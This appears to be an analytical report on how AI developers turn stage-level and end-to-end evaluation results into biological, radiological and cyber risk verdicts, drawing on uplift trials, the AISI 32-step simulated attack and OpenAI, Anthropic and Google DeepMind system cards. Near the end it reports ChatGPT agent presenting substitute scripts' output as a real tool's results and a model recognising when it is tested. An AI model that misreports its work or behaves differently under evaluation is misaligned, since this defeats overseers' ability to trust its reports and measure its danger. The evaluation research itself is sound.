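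The choice of expert panel also affects the result, especially for biology. The technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties from a biological plan at 2.6%, while the operational experts put it at 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure, which is under the 4% line. The average of the two panels, 11.1%, is over it. For revised plans, the operational ratings alone cross both biological lines, with 29% for delivery and 18.1% for mass casualties. Using the lower rating makes sense if an attack needs both technical and operational success, but it isn't precautionary.

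Graders in the study had to judge each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, so their success ratings can serve as conditional probabilities. Someone with the ratings for every stage could multiply them and compare the product with the graders' direct estimate for the whole plan, to check whether dividing the plan into stages swayed the graders.

Another rule combines the results from the four domains into one. Gupta and colleagues count a domain as showing uplift if it meets all four criteria. The radiological domain did, yet they summarize the study as below the threshold overall and slightly above it for radiological attacks. Krishna and colleagues also report a Nemesys Insights study, in which Nova 2.0 Lite stayed below the overall threshold despite a meaningful radiological uplift. This may be the same study, but Krishna and colleagues mention nearly 800 participants, and Gupta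 and colleagues don't name their model. Amazon's threshold concerns "a CBRN weapon", which includes a radiological weapon, so on a literal reading, crossing the threshold in one domain should be enough.

According to both accounts, Amazon acted on the radiological result. Krishna and colleagues say it improved its filters and monitoring. Gupta and colleagues say it also changed the model's training, and that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds afterward.

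### Fixing the rules in advance

Gupta and colleagues argue that evaluators should define measurable criteria before collecting data, so that nobody can rationalize the results afterwards and others can repeat the study. Their own results show why, since the same grades could be used to support opposite conclusions. A company that wanted to clear the model could cite the biological and nuclear results, while a critic could cite the expert-level instruction in all four domains.

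The radiological domain was the only one to meet all four criteria, and it would still have been the only one to pass if any one of them had been dropped. It also had the fewest teams using the model from the start, 35 compared with at least 45 in each of the other domains, so a larger sample doesn't explain the result.

A rule fixed early can still be a bad one. Gupta and colleagues chose thresholds of 10% and 70% in discussion with experts, and every domain cleared them easily. They expect to recalibrate their scoring and thresholds as models improve. That is reasonable, but if a new model gets a different verdict under new thresholds, readers won't know whether the model or the thresholds caused the change unless someone also applies the old thresholds to it.

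Evaluators should also fix the number of participants in advance, especially when they retest a model after adding safeguards. If a model is judged dangerous only when the uplift is statistically significant, it can pass a retest because fewer people took part.

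## When stage scores and whole-pathway results disagree

Some researchers have tested the same people or AI models on both the individual stages of a process and the whole process. The two results can support opposite conclusions even when the researchers have made no mistakes.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants received no instruction in laboratory methods and could try each task as often as they liked. The main outcome,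 registered in advance, was completing a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

Four people with AI and five without it completed the sequence. The table's single-task counts are calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.

| Outcome | Internet only (76 people) | With AI (77 people) | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
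| Handling small volumes of liquid | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 |
| Growing cells (core) | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 |
| Producing the virus (core) | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference in growing cells comes closest, as chance alone would produce a lead that large 5.9% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, that figure drops to 2.5%. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks because they considered each a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction for four tasks would lower the significance threshold to 1.25%, and the 2.5% result would not meet it.

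Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the group with AI was ahead at 21 of them.

Readers could cite this trial as evidence that AI gave novices either no uplift or a 1.4-fold uplift, but nine completions are too few to establish either. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. They would have needed roughly 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubled completion rate. The 95% interval for the ratio of completion rates runs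 from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial rules out neither the twofold uplift that Anthropic used as its threshold in trials with experts nor the possibility that AI made people less likely to finish.

The two results also measure different things. The completion rate counts only people who finished all three core tasks, while the pooled estimate also counts the progress of someone who grew cells because of AI help and then got stuck. The completion rate is the right measure for a policy about finished weapons, but the pooled estimate is more useful for finding out whether AI is starting to remove obstacles.

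The lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds. The steps within a task are consecutive, so if more people in one group start a task, that group will tend to stay ahead at the later steps even if AI gives no further help. The choice of steps also affects which group leads. At the halfway mark registered in advance for virus production, the group with AI was slightly behind, 13.0% to 13.2%. The group with AI was ahead in the 22-step analysis, which used an easier mark on the same measurement.

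### Why the task results don't multiply

An evaluator who had only the success rates for the three core tasks might multiply them to estimate the chance of completing the sequence. The result would be 1.2% without AI and 2.0% with it, or about 1.6 times as high. The actual rates were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. Multiplying therefore gives estimates that are far too low for both groups, and it makes AI appear to help much more than it did, since the group with AI actually did slightly worse.

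The multiplication fails because each rate covers everyone in the group, including people who failed the other tasks. It would need the success rate at each stage among people who had passed the earlier ones. Someone who is careful and persistent enough to produce the virus is also more likely than average to manage the DNA task. Without AI, 18% of the whole group assembled the DNA, but at least five of the nine people who produced the virus did. Participants also had to grow cells before they could attempt virus production, so multiplying those two rates counts the failures at growing cells twice.

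The same counts show how gains at single tasks can occur without more people completing the whole sequence. With AI, 14 people produced the virus, five more than without it, but only four of the 14 also completed the rest of the sequence. The organisers supplied the DNA needed for virus production, so people could produce the virus without having assembled any DNA themselves. With numbers this small, chance could explain the whole pattern.

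Cubing the 1.42 for a typical task, which gives 2.9, is also not a valid way to estimate the uplift for three tasks. For the core sequence, the same statistical model gives 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Hong and colleagues write that their data probably exclude an uplift above 2.6 times on a typical task, and they offer this as a factual basis for policy debates. This limit is useful for one task, but it does not cap the uplift for the whole pathway. If three consecutive stages each had a conditional gain of 2.6 times, the chance of completing all three would rise almost 18-fold.

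Even completing the tasks in this trial falls short of an end-to-end test, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one process.

### Larger gains on a computer

The gains were much larger when novices worked only on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biological problems, some with up to 13 hours allowed. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The coding tasks were done by 47 people who could program, each working either with AI or without it. The models were of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. People with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets. Four sets also had scores from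 experts who had only the internet, and people with AI beat the experts on three of them.

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that number is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high. For comparison, the largest odds ratio for a single task in the laboratory trial was 1.8, for growing cells, and the odds ratio for the core sequence was 0.8.

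The two studies used different people and different problems, so they don't isolate the effect of moving from a screen to a laboratory bench. They do suggest that a verdict could depend heavily on the kind of test. A developer who scored each stage with written problems could report help at nearly all of them, while one who ran a laboratory trial could report no significant help with the whole pathway. Hong and colleagues saw one reason for the gap in their participants' conversations with the models, which often recommended the wrong materials for the DNA task. People with AI requested materials sooner than the others but were no quicker to request the right ones.

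On the one set where AI did not help, the group without it scored 0.58 and the group with it scored 0.53. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the scientific paper on which the problem was based, and they suspect that AI's usual advantage is in finding such a paper. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes this result less reliable.

The models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. On one molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.49 and novices with AI scored 0.25. An evaluator who tests a model alone may therefore overestimate what a novice will achieve with it, at least until novices learn to use it better. Zhang and colleagues do not settle whether the gains they measured would carry over to physical laboratories.

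### A simulated attack in 32 steps

In cybersecurity, evaluators can watch a model attempt every step of an attack and also see whether it completes the whole attack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level exercises in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden "flag", according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, an April 2026 post by the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models. These exercises test one skill at a time. The institute also built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human 20 hours.

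Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview is 1.4 times as capable as Opus 4.6 when measured by steps, but it is also the first model to finish at all. Only Mythos Preview would cross the cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose, because the threshold depends on completed attacks.

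*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts in May. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber both reached full control of the network in their best attempts. These results do not include OpenAI's Astra, which came later.

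Long attacks magnify small differences in reliability. If a model must complete all 32 steps of an attack and has the same chance of success at each, its chance of finishing is that probability raised to the 32nd power. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones for scoring, so it matters whether a reliability figure is per step or per milestone.

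| Success at each part | Chance of finishing if the part is one of 32 steps | Chance of finishing if the part is one of 9 milestones |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 39% |
| 95% | 19% | 63% |
| 98% | 52% | 83% |
| 99% | 72% | 91% |

Under this simple assumption, a model must complete each step 96.3% of the time to finish 30% of its attempts, and 98.4% of the time to finish 60%. A test of one step would need about 900 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The end-to-end test shows the difference much more clearly, but ten attempts are still few. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable, a gap as large as 3 completions against 6 would still occur 37% of the time.

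The steps are not equally hard. If they were, a model that finishes 30% of the time would complete about 12 steps on average in its failed attempts. Mythos Preview completed about 18 in its seven failures, so the obstacles are probably concentrated later in the attack. The model's 73% score on the single-skill exercises can't be used in place of the missing step probabilities. A 73% chance of passing each of the 32 steps would give about a 1 in 24,000 chance of finishing, but the model finished three of its ten attempts. Evaluators choose expert-level exercises because they are difficult, whereas a real attack sequence includes many routine steps.

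The institute says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system, because its simulated network has no active defenders and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. If defenders had a 5% chance of stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps, a model that now finishes the simulation 60% of the time would finish about 12% of the time.

### Estimating rare success from milestones

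When a model never completes a whole task, evaluators can try to calculate its chance of doing so from its results on parts of the task. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues proposed dividing a task into milestones, setting up the situation an agent would face at the start of each, and running the agent several times from there. On one task, two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. From those 40 failures, Phuong and colleagues put the chance of completing the task in one go below 1 in 2,700, a lower figure than 40 attempts at the whole task could have supported.

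Højmark and colleagues examined the method later that year. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), they reported that milestone estimates can be lower than the rate at which agents actually complete a task. This can happen, for example, when an agent finds a route that skips a milestone or when successes share a cause. Suppose an agent understands the target system in 20% of its runs, and passes two milestones in those runs but neither in the rest. Testing each milestone separately gives a success rate of 20%, and multiplying the two rates gives 4%, but the agent passes both in 20% of runs. The laboratory trial had a similar problem, because people who succeeded at one task were more likely to succeed at another.

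Stage scores can also overstate how well an agent would do on the whole pathway. When an evaluator prepares a clean starting point for each milestone, the agent doesn't have to deal with the consequences of its earlier shortcuts and mistakes.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues add that an agent's chance of completing a task over many attempts depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Suppose a task has four milestones, and an agent has 20 tries in total, with a 5% chance of passing a milestone on each try. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs four successes out of 20 and has a 1.6% chance of finishing. If it has to start over after every failure, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance is about 0.01%.

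They applied this method to the 40 failures of the Gemini models to find how many tries an agent could have before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer is 185 tries if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. The stages and their results are the same in both cases.

Real attackers are probably somewhere in between. Participants in the laboratory trial could retry one task without losing their success at another, whereas an intruder who sets off an alarm may lose everything gained so far. An evaluator who calculates a risk from stage tests therefore has to state what happens after a setback, as well as how many tries the attacker gets. The calculation also assumes that an agent in real use is never more likely to pass a milestone than it was in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that evaluators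 can't check this assumption with the stage tests alone.

### Stage tests or end-to-end tests

One argument for stage tests is that end-to-end tests give little warning. A model that fails all ten attempts at a whole attack could still have a success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence, and the ten failures don't show whether it got stuck at step 2 or step 30. Opus 4.6 got halfway through the simulated attack at a time when no model had finished it. Evaluators can count the steps a model completes during an end-to-end test, as the AI Security Institute does, but this requires a simulation of the whole attack, and nobody has one for a biological attack.

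Stage tests are also safer than end-to-end tests. Hong and colleagues chose biologically unrelated materials for the different tasks so that participants could not combine them into anything dangerous. A realistic end-to-end test in biology would lose some of that protection. Harmless substitutes reduce the risk, but the evaluator must then argue that success with the substitute predicts success with the real material, and that argument becomes harder to check as the substitute becomes safer.

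Cost is a weaker argument against whole-pathway tests in cybersecurity than it used to be, because evaluators can rerun a simulation for each new model. It still matters when they want realism. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that tests now need active defenders, since models have outgrown simpler settings. They add that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. Whole-pathway testing in biology also takes a lot of labor, with eight weeks of work by 153 people producing nine completions.

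Stage tests can also show where a model gets stuck. In April, Mythos Preview failed the institute's other simulation, Cooling Tower, an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the test gave little information about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Someone who saw only the failure might miss this. By May, the newer version finished this simulation too, in 3 of 10 attempts.

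The case for end-to-end tests is that an attack involves work that belongs to no single stage. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, built the simulated attacks in *CyScenarioBench* in response to models that do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, choose between branches or fix their own errors. Irregular concludes that testing only separate tasks underestimates the risk, but its examples suggest that such testing overestimates the risk, because it misses these failures. Separate tests underestimate the risk when a model is good at recovering from mistakes or finds a way around a stage it can't pass.

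Adding "coordination" to the list of stages is a poor fix for the stage approach because attackers have to coordinate throughout, just as they have to evade detection throughout. It is better to start each stage with whatever the person or model produced in the previous one. The results are then real conditional probabilities, and a poor handover lowers the next stage's score. However, few participants reach the late stages, so those scores rest on very little data.

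End-to-end tests also have limits. A simulation represents one network or one recipe, and a model may succeed there because of a weakness that real targets don't share. The evaluator also chooses where the pathway begins and ends. For example, the AI Security Institute gave the model access to the network, so its result doesn't cover an attacker who still has to get in.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, which describes a method for scoring simulated attacks, recommends using both whole scenarios and harder tests of single tasks, because models are reaching the maximum score on many existing tests. If a model finishes a realistic end-to-end test despite a low score on some stage, the low score is not reassuring, because the model evidently got past that stage or around it. If a model fails the end-to-end test but does well at most stages, the verdict should depend on how many attempts it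 had and where it stopped. Ten failures at the same late step would suggest a real obstacle, though perhaps one that the next model will overcome. If the failures were spread across ten different steps, the model would seem slightly unreliable everywhere and might need only more attempts.

In biology, evaluators could start by testing pairs of neighbouring stages, which would cost less than a trial of the whole pathway. They would use harmless materials and carry each participant's own output from the first stage to the second. They could then compare each pair's result with the product of the two separate scores. If the results were close to the products, evaluators would have a reason to trust multiplying scores across more stages. If not, the size of the gap would show how much the separate scores had left out. In the Amazon study, graders judged both the stages and the whole, but only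 for written plans that nobody carried out.

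## How developers turn stage evidence into published verdicts

Developers have no end-to-end test in biology, so they have to base their verdicts on partial tests. They usually publish the results and the verdict together in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. Between February and August 2025, OpenAI published four cards that used the same kind of questions about the same five stages. Its verdict on biology changed during that time, but what it reported about the stages hardly changed.

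### OpenAI's biology verdicts in 2025

OpenAI wrote these long-form questions with Gryphon Scientific, and another OpenAI model marks the answers. OpenAI tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, which it trains to answer even unsafe requests. The public versions often refuse, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) covers a tool that searches the web and writes reports. A version without the final safety training scored above 20% at every stage, and OpenAI warned that the test was approaching saturation. OpenAI rated the tool Medium for chemical and biological risk, on a scale that then ran from Low to Critical, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI added that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, a capability that would have raised the rating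 to High.

OpenAI also said that its staff at the time used "indicators" to link test results to possible risk levels. If a result met or came close to an indicator's threshold, the company's Safety Advisory Group analysed the data further and then chose the level, which the indicator alone could not determine.

In April, OpenAI (2025) judged its o3 and o4-mini models to be below High. Both scored above 20% at every stage, the test was still near saturation, and OpenAI again wrote that the models could help experts with planning and were on the cusp of helping novices. The label changed from "Medium" to "below High" only because these were the first models OpenAI assessed under version 2 of its framework, which has no Medium level.

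ChatGPT agent, released in July, can browse websites, run code and carry out tasks for a user. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent and o3 with browsing both scored above 20% at every stage. This time OpenAI treated the agent as High, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August, OpenAI did the same for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.

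| Model | Five-stage questions | Verdict on biology | Main reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research (February) | Above 20% at every stage, near saturation | Medium | Helps experts plan; on the cusp of helping novices |
| o3 and o4-mini (April) | Above 20% at every stage, near saturation | Below High | Helps experts plan; on the cusp of helping novices |
| ChatGPT agent (July) | Above 20% at every stage | Treated as High | Small gains adding up in models already on the cusp |
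| gpt-5-thinking (August) | Seems able to combine information on all five stages | Treated as High | Readiness for future updates; still on the cusp |

OpenAI doesn't state a rule connecting the stage scores to the verdicts. It doesn't present 20% as a threshold, or say what it would conclude if a model passed 20% at four stages but not the fifth. Deep research, o3 and ChatGPT agent all passed 20% at every stage, but OpenAI treated only ChatGPT agent as High, so the 20% mark can't explain the difference.

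### From o3 to ChatGPT agent

The threshold did not change between April and July, and the agent did not clearly beat o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests either. It scored no higher than earlier models on virology troubleshooting. Like every earlier model, it scored below the 80% that experts reached by consensus on a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge.

The oddest result comes from ProtocolQA, a set of 108 questions in which a model must work out what went wrong in a published laboratory procedure. The median expert scored 42%. In April, o3 scored 43%, and OpenAI put it below High. In July, ChatGPT agent had the best score of any model in the comparison, though still below 42%, and OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI had by then lowered o3's score after further work to remove contamination, where a model may have found the answers instead of working them out. A reader who compared the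 two cards but missed that note would conclude that o3 had done better than ChatGPT agent, even though OpenAI judged o3 less dangerous.

The new evidence in July came mostly from people who used the agent. Eight staff at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found it better than o3 on tasks that depended on finding and comparing many sources, and roughly as capable on other tasks. They gave it ten very hard biology questions that required a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5. This is weak evidence that the agent was better, since a model no better than o3 would get at least four right about one time in 20.

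SecureBio's virologists also noticed that users could "stack" tasks more effectively than before, getting background knowledge, experimental design and practical help from a single request. OpenAI's five separate stage scores would not measure this improvement.

Seven other experts spent three to five hours each with a helpful-only version and rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could greatly help graduate students who already had laboratory experience. They were less worried about novices, who would still need practical skills and judgement. They also noted that the model made errors that could cause even semi-experienced users to lose months of work. OpenAI's High threshold is about novices, so this evidence doesn't clearly show that the agent crossed it.

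OpenAI didn't claim that it did. It argued that recent gains each looked minor but could together carry a model over the threshold, and that the earlier models had already been close. Some new evidence emerged between April and July, mainly about searching and combining sources, but the larger change was in how OpenAI handled doubt. In April it treated a model on the cusp as below High, while in July it considered being slightly past that point enough for precautions.

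The role of precaution is clearer with GPT-5. OpenAI treated it as High but had not done so for o3, although the threshold was the same and GPT-5 was hardly better at biology. In SecureBio's tests, gpt-5-thinking scored 41.4% and o3 scored 42.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and they scored 48.0% and 49.2% on a similar test of molecular biology. GPT-5 did somewhat better on the hardest general biology questions and somewhat worse on those about human pathogens. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 was still "on the cusp" of High, the phrase it had used for o3, and that it was treating the model as High mainly to prepare the organization for stronger versions.

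The newest OpenAI models with a published verdict are GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI determined that both "meet" the High threshold for biology and chemistry, which is firmer than its 2025 wording, "treat as". But thezvi also reports that scores on the tests for that level fell slightly. The drop didn't lower the verdict, which is sensible if the scores were already far above any plausible threshold, but it again shows that OpenAI doesn't derive the verdict directly from the latest scores.

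### OpenAI's cyber verdicts

The reasoning is easier to follow in cybersecurity, because OpenAI can run simulated attacks from start to finish. o3 solved 59% of professional-level challenges that test individual hacking skills when given 12 attempts at each. But neither o3 nor o4-mini could finish either of two simulated attacks unless OpenAI supplied code with part of the solution. OpenAI concluded from these failures that the models did not pose a high risk of running cyber operations on their own. This is close to judging a model by whether it can complete the whole pathway, though OpenAI did not set a completion rate that would have changed its conclusion.

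A rule based on milestones would have made o4-mini look more capable. In the easier of the two simulations, the model reached every milestone that OpenAI measured, without help, but did not finish the attack. This was possible because OpenAI had left out some necessary steps that were hard to detect automatically.

By August, OpenAI had five simulations and made 30 attempts at each. ChatGPT agent finished the easiest one once without hints, after failing all 16 attempts in July. OpenAI attributes the difference to the larger number of attempts. A model with a 1-in-30 chance of success on each attempt would fail 16 in a row 58% of the time. A small GPT-5 model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, finished the same simulation twice. OpenAI still placed the GPT-5 models below High, explaining that this simulation required little depth of skill. Finishing one simulation was therefore not enough for a High rating,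 and OpenAI had to decide which simulations counted.

Pattern Labs, a security firm that tested o3 and GPT-5 for OpenAI, relied on the hardest challenges to reach its verdicts. The models' average success rate in simulated network attacks rose from 29% with o3 to 49% with gpt-5-thinking, but neither model solved any of the four challenges the firm rated hard. Pattern Labs concluded both times that the model would give only limited assistance to a moderately skilled attacker. An evaluator who relied on the average instead could have reported a large increase.

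OpenAI cleared o3 partly because the model failed to finish a whole attack. The same failure would not have been enough to clear GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI (2026) described in September 2026 as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it has either of two abilities, and one of them doesn't involve a complete attack.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In May 2025, Anthropic declared that Claude Opus 4 had crossed CB-1, its lower biological threshold. Anterola and colleagues describe the decision as provisional and precautionary, and they report that Anthropic kept it for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.7 did not cross the higher threshold, CB-2.

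In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic wrote that the CB-1 threshold was so loosely specified that it was hard to be confident whether a model had crossed it. The CB-2 threshold had a similar problem, since many existing models would have crossed it on a literal reading. Anthropic assumed that the model had crossed CB-1, but for CB-2 it went by the danger the policy was meant to address and concluded that the model had not crossed. There is a reasonable argument for treating them differently, since a company that already has the CB-1 safeguards loses little by keeping them, while a false alarm at CB-2 could have serious drawbacks. But someone who knew only the wording and the test scores could not have predicted the verdicts.

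Anthropic's policy had also stopped naming the deciding tests. Version 3.2, from April 2026, instead requires a developer to make "a compelling argument" that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, but does not specify how the argument should treat a model that helps a great deal at some stages and not at others.

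The closest Anthropic has come to a numerical rule is the factor of two in its trials with experts. A fixed factor is easy to apply when the result is 1.1 or 5, but a result just under two can depend on how graders divide their marks. In an invented example, graders mark a written plan in two parts. People without the model score 20% on planning and 40% on laboratory work, and people with it score 60% and 50%. The model raises the total score by a factor of about 1.8 if the two parts count equally, and 2.3 if planning counts for three quarters of the marks.

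| Share of marks for planning | Total without the model | Total with the model | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 54% | 1.69 |
| 50% | 30% | 55% | 1.83 |
| 60% | 28% | 56% | 2.00 |

Each person's answers are the same in every row. If each item on the marking sheet earns one mark, graders could raise the result from 1.83 to 2.00 just by dividing the planning part into more items.

Google DeepMind's threshold is based on uplift in "reference scenarios", so its evaluators have to choose scenarios before they can divide them into stages. The wording leaves unclear whether uplift in one scenario would be enough. Anterola and colleagues, who sort scenarios by actor, target and method, match this threshold to a novice who uses a published procedure for a known agent. Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and found it had not reached the threshold.

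The invented pathway of six tasks shows why the choice matters. The model raises a beginner's chance of success from 1.2% to 4.86%. A specialist who has a 90% chance of completing each of tasks 2, 4 and 5 with or without AI, and who gets as much help as the beginner on tasks 1 and 3, goes from 17.5% to 31.5%. A doubling rule would flag only the beginner, whose chance rises fourfold, compared with 1.8-fold for the specialist. But the model adds 14 successes per 100 attempts by specialists and fewer than four per 100 by beginners. If the two groups made equally many attempts and did equal damage, specialists would account for most of the added harm.

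### The published evidence under other rules

OpenAI's published results are detailed enough to try some simple rules on them. The exercise below is only an illustration, because OpenAI doesn't use these rules and they are applied here to tests instead of stages. The threshold for each of three biology tests is an expert or human score that OpenAI published for comparison: 40% for virology troubleshooting, 42% for ProtocolQA and 63% for tacit knowledge. For GPT-5, the virology threshold is 22.1% because SecureBio had made the test harder.

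| Model | Virology | ProtocolQA | Tacit knowledge | Any test suffices | Every test required | OpenAI's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | Above | Below | Above | Crosses | No | Medium |
| o3, April figures | Above | Above | Above | Crosses | Crosses | Below High |
| o3, July figures | Above | Below | Above | Crosses | No | Below High |
| ChatGPT agent | Above | Below | Above | Crosses | No | Treated as High |
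| gpt-5-thinking | Above | Below | Above | Crosses | No | Treated as High |

If a rule requires a model to cross the line on only one test, every model crosses, including the two that OpenAI did not treat as High. If the rule requires every test, only o3 in April crosses, which OpenAI cleared, and it stops crossing once OpenAI corrects for contamination. Neither rule reproduces OpenAI's decisions. A rule based on the five-stage questions does no better, because with the line at 20%, deep research, o3 and ChatGPT agent all cross whether the rule requires one stage or all five. A whole-pathway rule gives no result for biology, because OpenAI had no test of the whole pathway.

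In cybersecurity, the rules give different results for the same tests. If finishing any simulation without help is enough, ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking-mini cross the threshold, while o3 and gpt-5-thinking don't. If a model has to finish every simulation, none of them crosses, which matches OpenAI's verdict. Adding simulations can only make crossing more likely under the "any" rule and less likely under the "every" rule. OpenAI increased the number of simulations from two to five between July and August, which could have changed a verdict under a strict version of either rule.

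### Whether the division alone has changed a verdict

None of these documents describes a developer reaching a different verdict by dividing the pathway differently while keeping the model, test results and threshold the same. The claim that this can happen so far rests only on arithmetic and invented examples.

Developers publish one division of the attack pathway and one verdict, so outsiders rarely see what verdict another division would have produced. SecureBio mapped parts of its GPT-5 testing to steps in OpenAI's internal analysis of the pathway, but OpenAI's system card lists only the five broad stages, so outsiders can't redo the analysis with different stage boundaries.

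In one GPT-5 evaluation, the way evaluators grouped tasks changed which model looked more capable. SecureBio gave helpful-only versions of o3 and gpt-5-thinking a DNA design task, once by itself and once with an added requirement related to evading screening. On the design task alone, o3 scored slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking (1.00 to 0.975). With the added requirement, gpt-5-thinking scored higher (0.58 to 0.49). OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for other reasons, so this difference did not decide the verdict.

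When published verdicts do differ, the reason is usually just that the companies' policies differ. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity in April 2026, added safeguards and started a programme of restricted access. The model had finished 2 of 10 attempts at the AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the same simulation but triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 had put off setting one, and version 3.0 dropped the category, though Anthropic kept testing its models for cyber abilities. The companies could therefore have agreed on every stage and score and still have responded differently.

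Baselines can have the same effect. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold compares a model with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's describes what the model can do without specifying a baseline. Anterola and colleagues conclude that one model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's. As described above, the main difference between the o3 and GPT-5 verdicts was precaution. Readers should rule out these explanations before attributing a disagreement between two companies to their choice of stages.

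### The case for holistic judgement

A committee can allow for problems in a test. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the agent apparently stopped making long series of searches and began answering after a single short step. It scored below o3 on two tests. Under a fixed rule, the lower scores would have counted as a loss of ability. In another task, the agent could not run a biological design tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results. A person reading the transcript can catch this, but automatic scoring might miss it.

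Developers can also weigh tests of very different quality more easily by judgement than by formula. For OpenAI's biology verdict on ChatGPT agent, the evidence included multiple-choice questions, written answers marked by a model, ten hand-picked questions, and the opinions of seven experts after a few hours' use. No obvious formula gives each of these the right weight. Developers would have to update a formula whenever a test became saturated or, like ProtocolQA, turned out to be contaminated.

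Developers also have reason not to publish their exact stages, questions and thresholds. Doing so would show attackers where models help most, and it would spoil the tests, because the questions could end up in models' training data. OpenAI can trust that its tacit-knowledge questions are uncontaminated because neither it nor Gryphon Scientific has published them.

Fixed rules also encourage companies to game tests. A company that knows 42% on one test triggers expensive safeguards has a reason to choose settings that produce 41%. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5 card that changing the length of a model's answers can change its scores. It used the longest setting it had trained, but a less careful company could choose a shorter one. The model's own behaviour may add to the problem. According to thezvi, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it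 was being tested. If a model behaves differently in tests, people who can consider other evidence are better placed to judge its danger than a rule based only on the score.

Finally, some errors do more harm than others, and how much more depends on the circumstances. OpenAI could not prove that ChatGPT agent was dangerous, but it had safeguards available and good reason to expect stronger models soon. Under a rule that required proof, it would have done nothing. Judgement lets a developer act on several small warnings at once, as OpenAI did in July 2025, and this is probably the best argument for it.

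### The case for rules set in advance

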